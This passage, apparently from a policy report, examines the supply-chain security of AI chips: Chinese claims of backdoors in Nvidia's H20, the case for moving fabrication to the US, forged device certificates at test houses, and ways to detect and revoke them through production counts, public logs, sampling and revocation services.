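China has raised the same doubt about American vendors. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a Hopper GPU that Nvidia had made less powerful to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and unnamed American experts' claims that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature.

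Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors for remote access or control. In an August 5 post, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they also had no kill switches and should not have them. A few days later, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster replied that the H20 was unsafe.

Nobody has published evidence of a backdoor in the H20, and Beijing had a commercial reason to discourage purchases because it wanted buyers to choose Chinese chips. But the American proposals the regulator cited were real. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, had recommended that the US government encourage vendors to build in location checks, and had discussed operating licenses for chips. It also said some firms already sold licenses that let the seller deactivate certain chip features remotely.

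Reber and CNAS both used the Clipper chip as a warning. The NSA developed this encryption chip in the 1990s with built-in access for government officials. CNAS argues that a well-designed mechanism needs no such access, while Reber argued that any such hardware control would help hackers and hostile states. A buyer in China has little way to tell whether a GPU gives officials access, because much of its firmware is closed.

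TSMC made the H20 in Taiwan, yet the regulator's published complaint was about Nvidia and the US government. Making the same chip in Arizona would not have addressed that complaint and might have strengthened it.

### The arguments over relocation

Relocating production to the United States has several advantages. A factory in Arizona is beyond the reach of an invasion of Taiwan, and a foreign state can't lawfully order its managers to do anything there. American inspectors could visit without another government's permission. If Congress made provisioning subject to inspection, the requirement would be easiest to enforce at a domestic site. The June 2026 draft of the Chip Security Act did not include such a requirement for pure foundries.

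Relocating these facilities to the United States may be enough for a US export-control official, who already trusts the American government and wants to know whether smugglers or a foreign service could forge an identity. Relocation doesn't stop recruitment or intrusion, but it makes a secret foreign order much less likely.

Moving chip production to the United States would not reassure a state that fears the US government. If China had to rely on attestations from American chips to verify an AI agreement, each site that moved from Taiwan to Arizona would put more of the process under the government that China was trying to check. Moving the same sites to China would give the United States the same problem. A neutral location would not guarantee trust either, since the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines.

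*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a design that doesn't depend on finding a trusted country. Each AI chip would have two security processors, made by rival blocs to the same specification, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Countries outside both blocs could trust the result as long as the blocs didn't collude. In the paper's illustrative example, duplication might raise the cost of security from 5 percent of the chip's cost to 10 percent. The two processors would still need an enclosure that both sides trusted, and existing accelerators have nothing like this. Joint oversight of a single factory might be easier to arrange.

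Relocation could also weaken a safeguard that the current geography makes possible, which is having different companies run wafer sort and final test. With a design like OpenTitan's, a vendor could have TSMC run wafer sort in Arizona and KYEC run final test in Taiwan, so that KYEC never handled the authentication secret. The vendor would lose that separation if a single Amkor campus did both steps, but it could avoid this by keeping wafer sort at TSMC.

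### Whether fewer sites are safer

A regulator can watch each site closely when there are only a few. Thirty inspectors working in three shifts could keep ten people at a single test house around the clock, but only about three at each of three test houses. Fewer people also know the procedures, and it is easier to compare unusual activity with a single normal pattern.

The opposing argument is that a compromise at a dominant site affects more chips. For cloning, concentration mostly affects the worst case. Suppose a vendor makes 900,000 chips with injected keys, and each test house has a 10 percent chance of logging the keys it handles. With one test house, there is a 10 percent chance that all 900,000 keys are exposed, so the expected number of exposed keys is 90,000. If three independent test houses each handle a third of the chips, the expected number is still 90,000, but the chance that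 every key is exposed falls to 0.1 percent.

Forging is different because one signer without a tight quota can produce as many identities as an attacker wants. If any of the three test houses can obtain certificates by itself, the chance that at least one is corrupt is about 27 percent, up from 10 percent with a single test house. If the signer requires evidence from all three before it issues a certificate, the chance that all are corrupt is 0.1 percent. Adding sites therefore makes forgery more likely unless the power to create an identity is divided among them.

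As with Myst, these figures assume that the sites are independent, which is doubtful when one government can give orders to all of them. KYEC and SPIL are separate companies, but a Taiwanese emergency decree could apply to both. TSMC's fabs in Arizona and Taiwan are under different governments but share a headquarters, process recipes and probably layouts. If they also share an HMAC key, a spy can steal it from either one.

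## Whether forged identities would be detected and revoked

A vendor that can't rule out a corrupt test house might still detect the forged identities later. A forged device certificate has a valid signature, so the vendor has to look for evidence in production counts, other records or the hardware that the certificate supposedly describes. It then has to revoke the forged identities, preferably without disabling its customers' real chips.

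### Duplicates and production counts

The simplest check is to look for a key or serial number that appears twice. This can expose a clone, or a forged chip that combines a real chip's serial number with a new key. It misses a forged chip with an unused serial number, and a clone whose original never reports.

Reconciliation, which compares the number of certificates with the number of good chips, can catch forgeries that have unique numbers, but only if the count of good chips is accurate and comes from someone other than the forger.

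### Example: one percentage point of yield

Suppose a vendor orders 10,000 wafers with 60 candidate dies each, 600,000 in total. The test house reports that 70 percent work and obtains 420,000 certificates. The true yield is 69 percent, so only 414,000 good dies exist. The other 6,000 certificates belong to keys made on a laptop. If the vendor knows its yield only to within one percentage point, the report looks normal.

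That uncertainty comes mainly from changes in yield as the foundry adjusts its process, and the test house is the one that measures yield. If each die failed independently, chance alone would typically vary the total by only about 350.

The vendor can do better by counting physical chips. The test house has to explain why 6,000 certified chips never arrived, perhaps by reporting them as lost in packaging. If it must also hand over every reject, it needs 6,000 dead chips to support that explanation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* recommends sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, where someone could count them. Even then, the totals would match if the test house kept one good, uncertified chip for each forged identity and handed over a dead chip in its place.

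### How Apple counts its own servers

Apple matches certificates to hardware for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests from its phones and computers. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing the server at the factory. It checks the server again at the data center, where several teams compare data from independent sources while an outside observer watches. The server receives its certificate only after this second check.

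Ernst & Young's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) describes the last step, in which people from three separate Apple teams must take part and each server must pass five checks. The software they use also confirms that the offline HSMs have issued no certificates outside these sessions. The auditor concluded that Apple's controls were effective from May 2025 to April 2026.

This arrangement would stop most of the forgeries described so far, because a laptop at a test house can't pass as a server in Apple's data center. But Apple owns the servers it certifies, whereas Nvidia sells GPUs to thousands of customers and can't easily examine each one after delivery.

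### Public logs of certificates

Major web browsers accept a website's certificate only with proof that it was submitted to public logs. These logs are append-only, and anyone can check that nobody has removed or changed an earlier entry. Each log combines its entries in a tree of hashes, so about 20 hashes can prove that a certificate is in a log of a million.

If verifiers of AI chips required proof that each certificate had been logged, a forger couldn't secretly stockpile certificates to use years later, because each one would have to appear in the log with a date, where the vendor could count it. If someone later stole the signing key, verifiers could still accept certificates logged before the theft and reject the rest.

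A public log of chip identities would record every identity the signer signed, even if no matching chip exists. Website owners can check similar logs for certificates they didn't request, but a nonexistent chip has no owner to notice the forgery. Buyers could each claim the entries for the chips they received, which would leave the forged entries unclaimed unless a dishonest buyer claimed them. Vendors might also object that a public log would reveal how many chips they make.

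Nvidia's public certificate site lists root and intermediate certificates and has a page for reporting a compromise, but it has no log of device certificates. Apple, however, uses Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centers, and its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in this fleet to reduce the risk of supply-chain attacks.

### Example: inspecting 3,000 chips

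Inspecting a random sample can reveal altered chips. If a fraction *p* of all chips is altered, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If one chip in 1,000 is altered, a sample of 3,000 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

That figure assumes the inspector recognizes every altered chip he examines. If he recognizes only half of them, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 78 percent. The imaging studies showed that recognition depends on the kind of change and the manufacturing process.

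Inspection on this scale would be expensive and slow. If each accelerator cost $30,000, cutting up 3,000 would destroy $90 million of hardware. Photographing one square millimeter of each would take a single microscope about 12 years at the speed Puschner and colleagues achieved on a 28-nanometer chip.

To find forged identities that have no chip, the inspector must choose identities from the registry at random and ask to see the hardware, because sampling real chips can't reveal them. If one identity in 1,000 has no chip, 3,000 requests have about a 95 percent chance of exposing at least one. The chip has to be powered on and sign the inspector's random number. A serial-number sticker isn't enough proof, since the dummy servers in the Supermicro case allegedly had those.

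### Inspectors on the production line

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes continuous oversight of the factories that make its "guarantee processor" security chips. An international body would install cameras and keep inspectors at every site, for example one from each major bloc at all times. Some manufacturing equipment might be locked to make only the approved design unless the body authorized a change.

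The body would choose test facilities at random and have someone other than the manufacturer test every chip. About one finished device in 1,000 would then undergo much longer tests, including unusual inputs and attempts at tampering. Inspectors would compare images of some of these chips with the design. Customers would receive devices at random, so an attacker couldn't arrange to buy a batch he had altered.

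Sampling one device in 1,000 works better against large attacks than small ones. If 1,000 devices have been altered, the chance of sampling at least one of them is 63 percent, but if 100 have been altered, it is about 10 percent. According to the paper, breaking rules on AI development would require many compromised devices, while stealing a powerful model might take only one.

The paper argues that even an imperfect version of these measures would probably make production harder to attack than finished devices. This is plausible for altered chips, which several people have to handle, but less convincing for forged identities, because an extra certificate request is a small file that wouldn't show up on camera. Inspectors would also need the signer's logs and an independent count of the chips.

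The scheme remains a proposal, and nobody appears to have tried it on a commercial production line. The paper calls for a trial batch made under full oversight, and for regular tests in which intelligence agencies and others are rewarded for defeating the scheme.

Cost estimates are scarce. Semiconductor Engineering gives a figure of at least $100,000 for connecting a factory to a shared ledger, excluding maintenance and readable identifiers for the chips. Larger factories would need larger systems.

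### Performance tests

A verifier can also test an identity by setting a task that only a real accelerator could finish in time. For example, it could send a large calculation with a random starting value and require a signed answer within a few seconds, which a laptop with a forged identity would be too slow to produce.

The test shows that the signer can use an accelerator, but not that it has one of its own. Suppose a data center lists 1,000 GPUs, but 200 of the identities are forged. If the verifier tests them one at a time, the 800 real GPUs can do the work for the other 200. If it gives all 1,000 a full load at once, the real GPUs need 25 percent longer to finish, which should be noticeable. With only ten forged identities, the delay would be about 1 percent, which ordinary variation in speed could hide.

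Testing all the GPUs at once interrupts the customer's work, so an operator would probably resist doing it often. The operator could also borrow GPUs from another site for the test, unless the deadline was short or the test was unannounced.

Gu and colleagues mention SAGE, a 2023 system that establishes trust in a GPU through software, using a protected program on the computer's Intel processor as the verifier. SAGE was designed to protect calculations on a GPU that is known to be present, which is a different problem from counting the GPUs behind a list of identities. There seems to be no public trial of a counting test against forged identities.

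### How a verifier learns that a certificate is canceled

Once the vendor identifies a forgery, it revokes the certificate. A verifier checks for revocation by sending the certificate's number and issuer to an online status service, which returns a signed answer. Nvidia's *API Documentation* lists the possible answers as "good", "revoked" and "unknown". Nvidia has offered the service for H100 device certificates since July 2023 and added its switch chips in August 2024, according to its *Releases*.

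Under the internet standard for certificate-status services, a "good" answer need only mean that the certificate hasn't been revoked. The issuer may have no record of creating it. A service that answered "unknown" for every certificate missing from the vendor's production records would expose any certificate signed secretly with a stolen key, but not a forgery that a dishonest factory had added to those records. Nvidia's page doesn't specify which certificates get which answer.

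Revocation also takes time to reach everyone. In Nvidia's example from September 2024, the answer is valid for 24 hours, so a verifier that saves it could accept a revoked chip for most of a day. The request can include a random number to ensure the answer is new, but this is optional. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a service that stores status data on the customer's premises, including at sites cut off from the internet. A revocation won't reach those sites until someone updates their copy.

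The vendor can also put a certificate on hold while it investigates. The verifier's report then includes a warning, according to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*. If a certificate in the chain has been revoked, Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the customer stop using the device or software and get a replacement.

### Canceling forgeries without canceling real chips

If the vendor revokes the certificate authority that a factory used, every certificate below it in the chain fails, because the verifier can't tell which of that authority's signatures were legitimate.

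Suppose one authority has certified 300,000 GPUs, and an insider has used it to forge 500 more identities. The vendor can revoke the forged identities individually if it knows which ones they are. Otherwise, it must either leave them in use or revoke the authority, which would also disable the 300,000 real chips. Few vendors would revoke the authority if their advice to customers with revoked chips is to replace the hardware.

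Smaller signing batches reduce the number of real chips disabled by each revocation. With a separate authority for every 5,000 GPUs, the vendor would need 60 authorities, and revoking one would disable at most 5,000 real chips. This helps most if the insider had access for only a few days. If he forged eight or nine identities in each batch throughout the production run, all 60 authorities would be suspect.

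Re-enrollment in the field means giving genuine chips new certificates after revoking the old ones. A working device key isn't enough to qualify a chip for a new certificate over the network, because each forged identity has one too. Someone has to check that the hardware is real, as Apple does when a server arrives. If each inspector checked 200 GPUs a day, a team of 30 could check 300,000 in 50 working days. If the factory also copied the device keys, the genuine chips would need new keys as well, because the clones would still work with new certificates for the old keys.

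A verifier can require endorsements from two independent parties before accepting a chip, as in the proposal to link foundry and packaging certificates. If the vendor discovered fraud at one party, it could replace that party's endorsement on every chip that still had a sound one from the other, without visiting each site. This works only if each party has its own evidence that the chip is genuine. If both sign a list prepared by the test house, the second signature adds no evidence.

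Apple applies a similar principle to whole servers. It requires software attestation based on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for components in its Google Cloud fleet that could leak user data if compromised. The fleet uses Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. A forger who could create only an Nvidia identity might therefore be unable to pass off a whole server as genuine, although Apple said it would introduce the full set of protections gradually.

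Using another company's verifier doesn't necessarily provide a second endorsement. Intel's Trust Authority service can check an Nvidia GPU with its own local software, but it gets the reference values and certificate status from Nvidia. If Nvidia's records included a forged GPU, Intel's verifier would have no independent basis for rejecting it.

### How many forged identities would matter

If the verifier in a location check asks for a particular chip by number, a newly forged identity is of little use. A smuggler who wants chip 17 to appear to be in Singapore needs that chip's device key, or a second certificate with the same number, which a duplicate check should catch. If the verifier only counts how many valid GPUs respond from Singapore, each forged identity can stand in for one missing GPU.

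A few hundred forged identities could therefore be worth a lot to a smuggler but would hide only a small part of a leading AI project. O'Gara and colleagues say that training a frontier system typically takes more than 100,000 H100s. The 6,000 false certificates in the yield example would cover about 6 percent of a 100,000-chip cluster. Forging identities for the whole cluster would far exceed a tight signing quota.

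In a chip registry, the distribution of forged identities matters as much as their total. A thousand forgeries in a national registry of a million chips would change the count by 0.1 percent. But if all of them were listed at one data center with 5,000 GPUs, a fifth of that site's declared hardware wouldn't exist. An inspector who chose 14 of the site's identities at random and asked to see the chips would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one forgery. If only ten of the 5,000 were forged, the inspector would have to check about 1,300 to have a 95 percent chance of finding one, but those forgeries could hide no more than ten GPUs.
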